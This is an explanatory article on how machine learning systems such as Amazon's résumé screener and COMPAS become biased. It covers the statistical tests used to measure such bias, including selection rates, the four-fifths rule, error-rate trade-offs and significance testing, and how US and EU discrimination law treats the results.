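# Testing Machine Learning Systems for Bias, and Whether Legislation Can Prohibit It

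## How automated decisions become biased and what discrimination law forbids

Algorithmic bias is the tendency of an automated system to produce worse results for some groups of people than for others. Most of the systems discussed here use machine learning, which means they apply statistical patterns that a computer extracted from records of past cases, rather than rules written by a programmer. Employers use them to sort job applicants, banks to decide on loans, landlords to screen tenants, and public agencies to choose which benefit claims to investigate. Discrimination law, which is older than nearly all of these tools, forbids decision makers to treat people worse because of protected characteristics such as race, sex, age and disability. In many settings it also forbids neutral-looking practices that harm a protected group without good reason. Testing for bias means measuring whether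 a system's outputs or errors differ between groups, but the results may not settle whether anyone broke the law.

*Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, describes a tool that Amazon began building in 2014 to review job applicants' résumés. A team at the company built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained them on résumés submitted over ten years. The models recognised about 50,000 terms, and the tool rated each candidate from one to five stars. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical posts were not gender-neutral. The models marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". They favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon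 edited the programs to neutralise the terms it had found, but had no guarantee that other terms would not have the same effect, and it disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

The account comes from five unnamed people, and Amazon declined to comment. Besides its sex bias, the tool often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and by the end its results looked almost random.

### From old résumés to a decision

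A résumé screener turns records into decisions in stages, and bias can enter at any stage. Most of the résumés in Amazon's training data came from men, so the models had far fewer women's careers to learn from, and the features that distinguish strong women's résumés from weak ones carried little weight in the data as a whole. Past applications also reflect who thought it was worth applying. Goodman argued in *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, that a tool that looks for résumés resembling its training data is almost certain to reproduce the existing workforce.

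How far Goodman's argument applies to other tools depends on the target, the quantity that the developer sets the model to predict. Personnel databases don't directly record who is a good employee, so developers use a stand-in, such as whether earlier recruiters hired the person or how a manager later rated them. If those recruiters passed over capable women, a model that predicts their choices perfectly will reject capable women too, yet it will score as highly accurate. More records of the same kind won't help, because the fault lies in what the records measure.

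Training then assigns weights to the features of a résumé. Some of these features, such as a postcode or the name of a college, are proxies, meaning that they carry information about a protected characteristic. In Amazon's data, the women's colleges were an obvious proxy, but nobody reading a single résumé would have identified the verbs as one.

Someone must choose a cut-off to turn scores into decisions. One of Dastin's sources said Amazon wanted to feed in 100 résumés, get back the top five and hire those people. With a cut-off that strict, small differences in score matter a great deal. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (EEOC, 1978), issued by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces the law against job discrimination, warn that evidence good enough to justify using a test as a pass/fail screen may be too weak to justify ranking people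 by it. A test may reliably weed out people who cannot do a job without helping to predict whether a candidate who scores 92 will do it better than one who scores 88.

How staff use the scores also affects the outcome. Amazon's recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied solely on them, according to Dastin's sources. (*Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes the tool as built but not used, which is hard to reconcile with Dastin's account.) Recruiters who read only the top of the list never see the people the model wrongly put at the bottom. Those who read further can correct some of these errors, but may favor candidates they find familiar.

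### Why deleting race or sex does not remove the bias

Withholding the protected characteristic from a model fails to prevent bias because other variables carry the same information, often in amounts too small to notice one at a time. Suppose a term appears on men's résumés 1.3 times as often as on women's. If twenty such terms occur independently of one another, the full set is about 190 times as common on men's résumés as on women's (1.3 to the power of 20). Real terms are not fully independent, so the true figure would be lower, but Amazon's models had 50,000 terms available.

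A model can be biased by sex even if its developer never tried to infer anyone's sex. The textbook chapter *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* explains that a model can predict an outcome directly from innocuous variables, and that removing race or gender from a rich dataset typically makes a negligible difference to the model's output. When the recorded outcomes are themselves skewed, some of the innocuous variables that predict them also track group membership.

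Withholding the characteristic can even make matters worse. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* cites the scholars Crystal Yang and Will Dobbie, who make this point about race in criminal sentencing. In hiring, for example, a two-year gap in employment might predict poor performance among men but not among women, many of whom took the time to raise children. A model given each applicant's sex can weigh the gap differently for the two groups. Without that information, the model has to apply some average penalty to everyone, which penalizes women for a pattern that holds only among men.

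Deleting a proxy may not help either. Many US states have "ban the box" laws, which stop employers from asking about criminal history, partly because a criminal record is a proxy for race. Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr found in a field experiment that employers discriminated more by race once these laws applied to them. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* interprets this result to mean either that the laws do more harm than good or that they need to be accompanied by much stronger enforcement of the existing ban on racial discrimination.

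### The basic measures

Take an invented screener that sorts 300 applicants, and suppose we knew which of them would do the job well.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 100 |
| Would do the job well | 100 | 50 |
| Screener advances | 80 | 28 |
| Advances, and would do well | 60 | 21 |
| Advances, but would not do well | 20 | 7 |

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. If 80 of 200 men and 28 of 100 women receive it, their selection rates are 40% and 28%. The impact ratio divides a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, which gives 0.28 / 0.40 = 0.70 for women.

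Neither figure measures whether the screener chose well. Judging that requires the base rate, which is the share of a group that has the outcome being predicted. Here the outcome is doing the job well, and the base rate is 50% for both sexes. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the system flags as having it, which is 20 of the 100 unsuitable men (20%) and 7 of the 50 unsuitable women (14%). Predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, which is 60 of 80 men and 21 of 28 women, or 75% for both.

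An employer could therefore truthfully say that men and women who pass this screener are equally likely to be capable. Yet the screener rejects 40% of the capable men (40 of 100) and 58% of the capable women (29 of 50). Such conflicts between measures are common, and some are mathematically unavoidable. Which error matters most depends on how being flagged affects a person. In hiring, a false positive benefits the applicant, and the people harmed are the capable applicants who are rejected. In a fraud investigation, the false positives are innocent people under suspicion.

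Real employers do not have the data in the table's second row, because they learn how people perform only after hiring them and never learn how rejected applicants would have performed. Selection rates can be calculated from just the applicants' groups and the decisions, which helps explain why US employment practice relies on them so heavily.

The best-known test is the four-fifths rule. Under the Uniform Guidelines, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, and generally do not treat a higher rate as such evidence. The invented screener's ratio of 0.70 is below that threshold, and it would have needed to advance 32 women to reach 0.80.

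The impact ratio can change with the cut-off. Suppose the screener awards stars and the table shows the results of a four-star cut-off. If only 20 men and 4 women have five stars, a five-star cut-off produces selection rates of 10% and 4% and an impact ratio of 0.40. If 160 men and 70 women have at least three stars, a three-star cut-off produces rates of 80% and 70% and a ratio of 0.875, so the employer clears the threshold without changing the model.

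Under the EEOC's rule, smaller differences can still count as adverse impact if they are statistically and practically significant, or if the employer's conduct discouraged one group from applying. Larger differences may not count if they rest on small numbers, or if special recruiting made the pool of minority or female candidates atypical. If an employer selects 8 of 20 men and 3 of 10 women, for example, the ratio is 0.75, but selecting one more woman would raise it to 1. An employer that selects 40% of 50,000 men and 36% of 50,000 women passes the rule with a ratio of 0.90, even though chance could not plausibly explain the gap and 2,000 more women would have been selected at the men's rate. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) objects to fixed thresholds because they raise false alarms in small groups and miss real disparities in large ones.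 Ferrara proposes statistical tests that adapt to the size of the group and identify when there are too few data to detect unfairness at all.

If an employer has not kept the required data and employs fewer members of a group than the relevant labour market would suggest, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing records. The guidelines cover only race, sex and ethnic group, not age or disability. They are not law, and courts have often deferred to them but are not required to. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that by late October 2026 a proposal to rescind the guidelines had gone to the White House for review. While the guidelines have been in place, the EEOC has treated software like any other selection procedure. Its *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how the existing requirements may apply to hiring tools that use artificial intelligence.

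### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Courts have developed two ways to prove it.

Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic, as when an employer tells a woman that a job is for men. Employers rarely state such a motive openly, so the Supreme Court devised a sequence of proof for cases that rest on circumstantial evidence. The applicant first shows that they belong to a protected group, were qualified, and were rejected, and that the job stayed open or went to someone outside the group. The employer must then offer a legitimate reason for the rejection, and the applicant must prove that this reason is a pretext. Much of the argument is about what the employer would have done if only the applicant's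 race or sex had been different.

A screener that subtracted points for being female would be an example of disparate treatment. But a developer who wanted to discriminate would be unlikely to write this into the code, since proxies are easy to find, and most reported cases of discrimination in machine learning were unintentional. Disparate treatment matters more for developers who use race or sex to reduce a disparity, since they too may be making decisions because of a protected characteristic.

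Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice causes unjustified harm to a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. The law firm Parsons Behle & Latimer (2026) gives the example of a rule that employees must be able to lift 100 pounds, which may exclude far more women than men and is unlawful unless business necessity justifies it.

The doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1971. Duke Power, an electricity company, had introduced aptitude tests for promotion on the day the Civil Rights Act took effect. Black workers did worse on them, and the Court pointed to unequal schooling as an explanation. It held that the Act prohibits even facially neutral practices if they exclude Black workers and cannot be shown to relate to job performance. Readers of the case have drawn two purposes from it. The timing of the tests suggests that the doctrine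 is meant to detect concealed intent through its effects. The remarks about schooling suggest a more ambitious aim of preventing employers from passing on the results of earlier injustice without a business reason. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* notes that the more ambitious reading is thought to have lost influence over the years.

In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court added that workers could still win by pointing to a less harmful alternative. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), it also required workers to prove that the employer's practice was not justified. Congress put the burden of proving justification back on employers in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The Act also codified disparate-impact doctrine, as the human resources association SHRM notes.

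The applicant must first show that a particular employment practice causes a disparity. For the screener in the table, that would be the gap between 40% and 28% at the screening stage; a general shortage of women on the payroll would not be enough. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court rejected the defence that later rounds made up the difference, though under the Uniform Guidelines agencies will usually take no action over a single component if the whole process shows no adverse impact. The legal scholar Pauline Kim has pointed out that the requirement to identify a particular practice developed around written tests. With an opaque model that combines many variables, it is unclear what the applicant should name as the practice. The 1991 Act partly addresses this problem by letting a claimant treat a decision process as one practice when its elements cannot be separated for analysis.

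The employer must then prove that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. The guidelines accept three kinds of evidence: data showing that scores predict or correlate with important elements of job performance, proof that the test's content is representative of the work, or proof that it measures a trait the job demands. Machine learning strains the doctrine most at this step because it works by finding correlations. Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst therefore argue that almost any model will pass, provided its target looks related to the job. Kim disagrees, arguing that the statute itself is strong enough to deal with such models even if the case law is not. I think the answer depends largely on how closely a court examines the target. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, says the question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires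 (Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*).

An employer that proves business necessity still loses if the applicant can show that it refused to adopt an alternative practice that would serve the same purpose with less disparity. This is hard for applicants to show because they don't know how the business or its software works. The guidelines go further than the court procedure, saying that an employer's validity study should itself include a search for suitable alternatives with less adverse impact. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* suggests that if Amazon had been sued over its tool, it might have pleaded business necessity and the lack of an effective alternative. That defense would have been much less convincing once somebody at the company knew of the bias, since adjusting the algorithm was an obvious alternative.

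These provisions remain in force in December 2026. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) has declared them unconstitutional as the EEOC interprets them, but according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), that opinion lacks the force of law.

### Indirect discrimination in Europe

European Union law makes a similar distinction. Direct discrimination, the counterpart of disparate treatment, means treating a person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. The EU's equality directives, including the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, define indirect discrimination, the counterpart of disparate impact, as an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice that would put members of a protected group at a particular disadvantage compared with other people. They allow such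 a measure if a legitimate aim objectively justifies it and the means of achieving that aim are appropriate and necessary, a requirement lawyers call proportionality.

The gap in the screener's selection rates would be evidence of particular disadvantage under the directives, which contain no four-fifths threshold. Picking capable staff from a large pool is plainly a legitimate aim. The employer would then have to show that the scores help to achieve it and that no less harmful method would work as well. In Europe, once the facts raise a presumption of discrimination, the employer must prove that the method is necessary, whereas under Title VII the applicant must prove that a better alternative exists.

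### Three questions behind one word

People who call a system biased may mean that its outcomes differ between groups, that it makes more mistakes about one group, or that it breaks the law. The invented screener's outcomes do differ, with an impact ratio of 0.70. Whether it makes more mistakes about women depends on which mistakes are counted. It turns away capable women more often than capable men, but the women and men it advances are equally likely to be capable. Whether it is unlawful depends on facts not in the table, chiefly what the job requires and what other methods the employer had.

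Selection rates alone do not show whether a rule is discriminatory. The 100-pound lifting rule produces very unequal outcomes, but it may be both accurate and lawful where the work really involves such loads. Ferrara describes the reverse case, in which a model favours a group on one feature and marks it down on another, so that the two effects cancel and the selection rates match. An auditor who compared only those rates would find nothing wrong, even though individual members of the group still face a different standard because of who they are.

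## What the mathematics of fairness tests can and cannot establish

In 2016 the software COMPAS failed one common test of bias and passed another. COMPAS, sold by Northpointe, scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending, and courts use the scores in decisions such as whom to release before trial. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a test by the news organisation ProPublica. ProPublica obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, matched them to later criminal records by name and date of birth, and looked for a new arrest within two years. It counted scores of 5 and above, which COMPAS labels medium or high risk, as predictions of reoffending.

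| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, rated low | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, rated medium or high | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, rated low | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, rated medium or high | 1,369 | 505 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica drew attention to the false positive rates. Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. The false negative rate, the share of people with the outcome whom a system fails to flag, was higher for white defendants. COMPAS gave a low score to almost half of the white defendants who reoffended.

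Northpointe defended the tool by pointing to its predictive value. A judge can expect roughly six in ten defendants with a medium or high score to reoffend, whatever their race. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, the vendor's summary of its reply, "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. ProPublica replied that the tool looks different to the defendants it wrongly classes as future criminals.

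Neither side miscalculated, but ProPublica's data contained an error. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a mistake with the cut-off date for screening left too many reoffenders in the dataset and raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake barely changes the error rates, because each is calculated only from people who reoffended or only from people who did not. It does change predictive value, which is calculated from both groups together.

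The scores also fell further short of the vendor's criterion when ProPublica compared women with men. Of the women rated high risk, 47.5% reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but Broward County didn't use it.

### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how arithmetic ties the two findings together. Write p for a group's base rate, PPV for predictive value, FNR for the false negative rate and FPR for the false positive rate. Then, for any group and any system that sorts people into flagged and not flagged:

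FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For example, in a group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 50%, 500 reoffend. A tool with a false negative rate of 0.3 correctly flags 350 of them. If its positive predictive value is 0.6, those 350 are 60% of everyone it flags, so it flags about 583 people, of whom 233 do not reoffend. Its false positive rate is therefore 233 out of the 500 people who do not reoffend, or 47%.

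Suppose a second group of 1,000 people has a base rate of 20% and the tool's other two figures stay the same. The tool catches 140 of the 200 reoffenders and flags about 233 people, 93 of them wrongly. Because 800 people in this group do not reoffend, the false positive rate is only 12%. Flags are equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in both, but someone who does not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in the group with the higher base rate.

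If the tool has a 12% false positive rate and a predictive value of 0.6 for both groups, the identity implies that it must miss 82.5% of the reoffenders in the group with the higher base rate, compared with 30% in the other.

In Broward County the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so with equal predictive value, the error rates had to differ somewhat between the groups. The identity alone does not determine by how much. If COMPAS had given white defendants the same predictive value and false negative rate as Black defendants, the white false positive rate would have been 27%. The recorded false positive rates were 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, a wider gap, partly because the tool flagged Black reoffenders more readily than white ones. The mathematics therefore did not make a gap of that size inevitable.

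The imbalance matters most when a flag brings a penalty. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives a heavier sentence to everyone above the cut-off and a lighter one to everyone below it. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average sentences equals the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a medium or high score meant 100 days in jail and a low score meant none, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve an average of 45 days, and their white counterparts 23.

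Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that state a probability, before anyone chooses a cut-off. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who receive a score of, say, 0.3, 30% have the outcome.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome receive the same average score in each group.
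- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome receive the same average score in each group.

Their theorem states that a scoring method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

If a tool is calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, p. Let x be the average score of people with the outcome and y the average score of people without it. Then p = px + (1 − p)y, which rearranges to y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x). The balance conditions require both groups to have the same x and the same y. But if x is 0.7, y is 0.3 for a group with a base rate of 50% and 0.075 for a group with a base rate of 20%. When base rates differ, the groups can share both averages only if x is 1 and y is 0, which requires the tool to predict every outcome perfectly.

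COMPAS is far from meeting the exception for perfect prediction. ProPublica calculated that it ranked a random pair of defendants correctly by risk 63.6% of the time. The exception for equal base rates is also weaker than it sounds, because the easiest way to use it is to give everyone the same score, which satisfies all three conditions but makes the score useless.

The theorem holds whether or not the method uses race, and it applies to human judges as well as software. So a failure on one of these measures doesn't show that the tool is badly built. The theorem also doesn't establish which condition should be relaxed.

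It also assumes that the recorded outcomes reflect what people actually did. The base rates of 51% and 39% are arrest rates, which depend on policing as well as on people's behavior. If police catch a larger share of offenders in one group, a tool can be perfectly calibrated to arrests and still overstate that group's offending. No mathematical test can reveal this from the same records. Audits of systems in use have found wrongly chosen prediction targets of this kind.

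### How much room there is for approximate fairness

*The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) argues that the impossibility theorems have discouraged practitioners from trying to satisfy several fairness measures at once, even though the theorems rule out only exact equality, which hardly anybody needs. Few people would object, for example, if the false positive rate were 20% for one group and 22% for another.

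They derive a formula for the share of all possible pairs of error rates that can keep the differences between groups in false positive rate, false negative rate and overall accuracy within a chosen tolerance. If γ is the largest difference tolerated on each measure and d is the difference in base rates, the share is 4γ/d − 4γ²/d². With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the share is 75% when base rates are 20 points apart and 44% when they are 40 points apart. These shares include many useless systems, such as a coin toss, which is wrong half the time for every group.

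Replacing accuracy with predictive value makes the algebra intractable, so Bell and colleagues had a computer enumerate the solutions on a grid. The number of workable combinations rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points. At 5 points, solutions were plentiful as long as the base rates differed by less than about 20 points, and most plentiful when both base rates were near 50%.

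The COMPAS base rates fall within that range. Suppose a tool had predictive values of 65% for Black defendants and 60% for white defendants, and false negative rates of 55% and 50%. The identity gives false positive rates of about 25% and 21%, so the two groups would differ by no more than 5 points on each measure. But the tool would miss about half of all reoffenders. COMPAS also could not reach these figures with one cut-off for everybody. At the cut-off ProPublica used, it already missed 48% of white reoffenders but only 28% of Black ones. Someone would have to set a higher cut-off for Black defendants, which means deciding by race, or build a different model.

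Bell and colleagues also looked for fair selections in five real datasets, covering exam results, loans, diabetes and census records. They used an optimisation program that tried to choose a given number of people so that the three measures came within tolerance and 30% of the choices were errors. For predicting employment in New York by race, it succeeded at every selection size. For a diabetes dataset in which 90% of the women and 45% of the men had the outcome, it succeeded only when choosing 5% to 10% of patients. For Ukrainian pupils' exam results in German, comparing town with country pupils, it found no solution.

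These searches used the true outcomes. They prove that a fair list of people exists, and the paper notes that some function could always reproduce it. But a lender or a court has to choose before the outcomes are known, and may have no data that would lead to that list. In *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder (2022) describe a more practical method, which adjusts the outputs of an already trained model to satisfy three kinds of fairness with small violations. In their experiments, this reduced performance only slightly.

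This is consistent with the work of Kleinberg and colleagues, who proved an approximate version of their theorem: if a method nearly meets the three conditions, then either its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The disagreement is over what counts as "nearly". When base rates differ by 10 to 15 points, which Bell and colleagues describe as common, a method can meet all three conditions to within 5 points. A developer who claims that this is impossible with a gap of that size ought to show that they tried, but the claim is much more credible when the gap is 40 points.

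### When a gap is large and when it is real

All the measures so far treat the counts as exact, but an auditor usually has a sample. The auditor must distinguish how large a disparity is from how confident one can be that it didn't arise by chance. The four-fifths rule addresses the size, while a significance test calculates how often a gap at least as large would appear by chance if the groups had the same prospects. By convention, a result is significant if this probability, called the p-value, is below 5%.

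If an employer selects 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women, the impact ratio is 0.70, which fails the four-fifths rule. Yet Fisher's exact test, a standard choice for small samples, gives a p-value of 0.52, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about half the time.

Another employer selects 50% of 10,000 men and 45% of 10,000 women. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.90, which passes. But the gap is about seven times its standard error, the typical size of chance variation, and chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a hundred billion trials.

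A confidence interval gives the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data. For the small employer, the 95% interval for the impact ratio runs from about 0.33 to 1.47, so the data are compatible with both severe discrimination against women and a preference for them. For the large employer, it runs from 0.87 to 0.93, so the disparity is almost certainly real and almost certainly small enough to pass the four-fifths rule. Statistics cannot determine whether a true ratio of 0.90 is acceptable.

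The four-fifths rule often gives false alarms in small samples. If everyone in two groups of 20 has a 50% chance of selection, the lower selection rate will fall below four-fifths of the higher one about 46% of the time. Significance tests have the opposite weakness and can miss real disparities in small samples, because their results depend heavily on sample size. A difference between selection rates of 50% and 40%, exactly at the four-fifths threshold, becomes statistically significant only at about 190 people per group. An employer with 100 applicants of each sex could use the same process as a larger employer, produce the same disparity, and still pass the test.

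### Small groups, intersections and repeated tests

Testing by race and by sex separately can hide a disparity that affects people defined by both. For example, an employer might have 100 applicants in each of four groups and select 60 Black men, 40 Black women, 40 white men and 60 white women. Half of the applicants of each race and half of each sex are selected, so the ratio of selection rates is 1 for both race and sex. But Black women are selected at two-thirds the rate of Black men, and white men at two-thirds the rate of white women.

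The obvious remedy is to test every combination, but the groups quickly become small. Two sexes, five racial groups and three age bands make 30 combinations. Even 600 applicants for one job would leave an average of only 20 in each, and with groups of that size the four-fifths rule gives the wrong result nearly half the time. The rule is even less reliable with many groups, because it compares each group with the one that has the highest selection rate, and among 30 small groups the highest rate is probably partly due to luck.

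Running more tests also produces more false alarms. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. Comparing 29 groups with the top one would then require a p-value below 0.0017, so even a gap of 10 of 20 selected against 1 of 20, with a p-value of 0.003, would not count as significant. An audit of intersectional groups can therefore report false disparities or miss almost all real ones, depending on its significance threshold, which few readers of its summary would notice.

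Ferrara proposes size-adaptive tests for this situation. They use a conventional test for large groups and Bayesian inference (which updates a prior estimate as data arrive) for small ones, and they give the smallest disparity detectable in each group's data. That figure is worth publishing with any finding of no disparity, since such a finding means little if the test could have detected only an enormous one.

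The impossibility results are also more restrictive for intersectional groups. A group's base rate lies between those of its subgroups, so splitting groups further can widen the largest difference in base rates but never narrow it. Bell and colleagues accordingly found that fewer systems can satisfy several measures when race and sex are considered together.

### Prices that leave nothing to chance

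Insurers and lenders set prices as well as making yes-or-no decisions. An auditor typically tests prices with regression, which estimates how much they differ between groups after allowing for legitimate factors such as accident risk. The auditor then uses the standard error reported by the software to judge whether the difference is statistically significant.

*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) shows that the usual regression standard errors are wrong for most pricing algorithms. The textbook formula assumes that two identical customers could receive different prices because of random noise, but a pricing algorithm generally returns the same quote for the same profile. The regression leaves some price differences unexplained because it is a cruder formula than the insurer's own. These differences follow patterns, for instance by territory, that may correlate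 with race.

Another formula, the sandwich estimator, allows for this. Huang and Hooker applied it to quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois for one standard customer, a 30-year-old schoolteacher with a Toyota Camry, across 923 postcodes. The corrected standard errors ranged from 0.69 to 1.78 times the usual ones. Since the usual errors can be too large or too small, an auditor can't guard against the mistake simply by being more cautious.

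Tests for proxies were even less accurate. To see whether a rating factor acts as a proxy for race, an auditor fits one regression without race and another with it, then checks how much the factor's coefficient (its estimated effect on the price) changes. Standard practice treats the two regressions as independent. But they use the same prices, so their errors largely cancel when the coefficients are compared, and ignoring this made the standard error of the change about twelve times too large. For one insurer, the coefficient changed by 22%, which was 1.07 standard errors under the usual test, well short of significance, and 12.59 after the correction.

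None of the 34 insurers showed significant proxy discrimination under the usual formula, but all 34 did under the corrected one. Huang and Hooker flagged only 16 because they also required the coefficient to change by at least 10%, a threshold they describe as a matter of judgement.

In an ordinary significance test, an insurer passes unless the data show a disparity, so a small sample helps it. An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by starting from the assumption that the disparity exceeds a stated tolerance. The insurer passes only if the data show otherwise. When the sample is too small to tell, the result is "insufficient information" instead of a pass.

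All 34 insurers failed this test, with quotes $34 to $158 a year higher in postcodes where most residents belong to minorities than in white postcodes of comparable risk. They all failed partly because Huang and Hooker required the gap to stay within 5% of the average premium as well as within a four-fifths ratio. The insurer with the smallest gap charged 9% more in minority postcodes, which a four-fifths test alone would have accepted.

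The results are limited evidence against these particular companies. The analysis controlled for only two factors, average claims cost and whether the postcode was in Chicago, and the industry disputes that the claims measure reflects each insurer's own risks. The statistical point does not depend on that dispute, but it does depend on treating the profiles as a sample from a larger population. An auditor who could submit every customer's profile would know the gap exactly and need no standard error.

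### Why no metric is the legal test

Measuring a disparity precisely resolves only part of a discrimination claim. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) criticize computer scientists for taking one rule of thumb from US employment regulation and calling it "disparate impact", the name of the whole legal doctrine. They argue that falling below the four-fifths threshold is neither necessary nor sufficient for liability in court, and that judges give more weight to significance tests.

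The parties must settle whom to compare before anyone can run either kind of test. If women say that a fire service in Brooklyn excluded them, the relevant population might be the borough or all of New York City, and claims have failed because the claimant chose too broad a group. The employer's justification and the search for alternatives come next, and selection rates don't measure either of them.

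The software version of the rule differs from the original in other ways. One influential definition divides by the majority group's rate, whereas the regulation divides by the highest rate, so the two differ whenever a minority group has the highest rate. The result also depends on whether one counts approvals or refusals. If a benefits office approves 98% of one group's claims and 90% of another's, the ratio of approvals is 0.92, which comfortably passes, but the second group's claims are five times as likely to be refused.

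Watkins and colleagues found a suggested 80% threshold in six of the seven fairness toolkits they examined. Aequitas, a widely used open-source toolkit, applied the threshold to false positive rates as well and passed any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25. Microsoft's Fairlearn had no threshold, and the researchers came across a data scientist who noticed this and took the 80% figure from a rival toolkit.

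European courts deliberately avoid a fixed formula for discrimination. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) reviewed the case law of the European Court of Justice and national courts and found that judges decide case by case who counts as disadvantaged, whom to compare them with, how large a disparity matters and what evidence to admit. The answers vary with the kind of harm and the country's history. Wachter and colleagues call this "contextual equality" and regard the flexibility as a strength. They warn that a developer who writes one metric and threshold into code takes over choices that belong to the courts, and may well choose the metric that makes the product look fairest.

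"Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated" argues that courts still need statistics, because people often don't know that an algorithm has put them at a disadvantage and can no longer rely on intuition to prompt a complaint. The paper proposes conditional demographic disparity as a standard piece of evidence. This measure shows whether, among people who are alike on a relevant factor, a group makes up a larger share of those rejected than of those accepted.

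A firm might fill two kinds of post. For the first, it selects 60 of 100 male applicants and 12 of 20 female applicants; for the second, 4 of 20 men and 20 of 100 women. Overall, it selects 53% of the men and 27% of the women. Yet it selects men and women at the same rate within each post, 60% for the first and 20% for the second. The overall gap arises because most of the women, but few of the men, applied for the post that was harder to get.

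Whether this clears the firm of discrimination depends on why women applied where they did, and on whether it is legitimate to control for the type of post. If the firm had steered women towards the crowded post, comparing men and women within each post would conceal the discrimination. The same problem arises in the regressions of insurance prices, because someone has to decide which rating factors are legitimate before the auditor can control for them, and statistics can't settle that question.

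*Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) gives what seems the right reply to the more sweeping criticisms. Its team of computer scientists, lawyers and staff from the job platform InfoJobs designed a system for monitoring hiring algorithms in Europe. The lawyers accepted that a court could find discrimination despite a good score on a metric, or find a disadvantage lawful despite a bad one. They still wanted several metrics at several stages of hiring, to help identify where to investigate. The platform's staff asked for recommended thresholds for triggering alerts and for minimum numbers of candidates. Alerts need a threshold even if the law has none, but it is a mistake to treat the absence of an alert as a ruling that there is no unlawful discrimination.

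### What happens when a statute names a metric

Legislators who want bias testing must decide whether to specify what the test should measure. Demirchyan's *Algorithmic fairness* (August 2025) examined bills in the US Congress and several states and found that they required assessments for discrimination without defining fairness. A developer can then choose to report a measure its system passes, even if critics can point to others it fails. Both sides in the COMPAS dispute could have claimed to satisfy such a law.

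When a law names one metric, companies can no longer choose their own, and regulators can compare one company with another. New York City did this when it required an impact ratio for hiring tools. The ratio is based on selection rates, which can be calculated without performance records, so flaws in those records can't affect it.

The same metric can cause errors in other settings. Suppose a law required public agencies to flag equal shares of every group, and one group had a base rate of 50% and another 20%. A system that flagged all the right people and nobody else would break that law. To comply by flagging 40% of each group, it would have to miss a fifth of the true cases in the first and wrongly flag a quarter of the people in the second who should not be flagged. Demirchyan points out that if a life-threatening condition is more common in one group, equalising the rate of diagnosis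 endangers that group's patients.

Demirchyan recommends that statutes assign particular definitions of fairness to particular uses. That would help, but a category such as "criminal justice" is too coarse, because a risk score might decide who stays in jail or who is offered drug treatment, and the harmful error is different in each case. It would be better to choose the definition based on what happens to the person flagged. Statutes should use the false positive rate when a flag leads to detention or an investigation, and the false negative rate when it leads to help.

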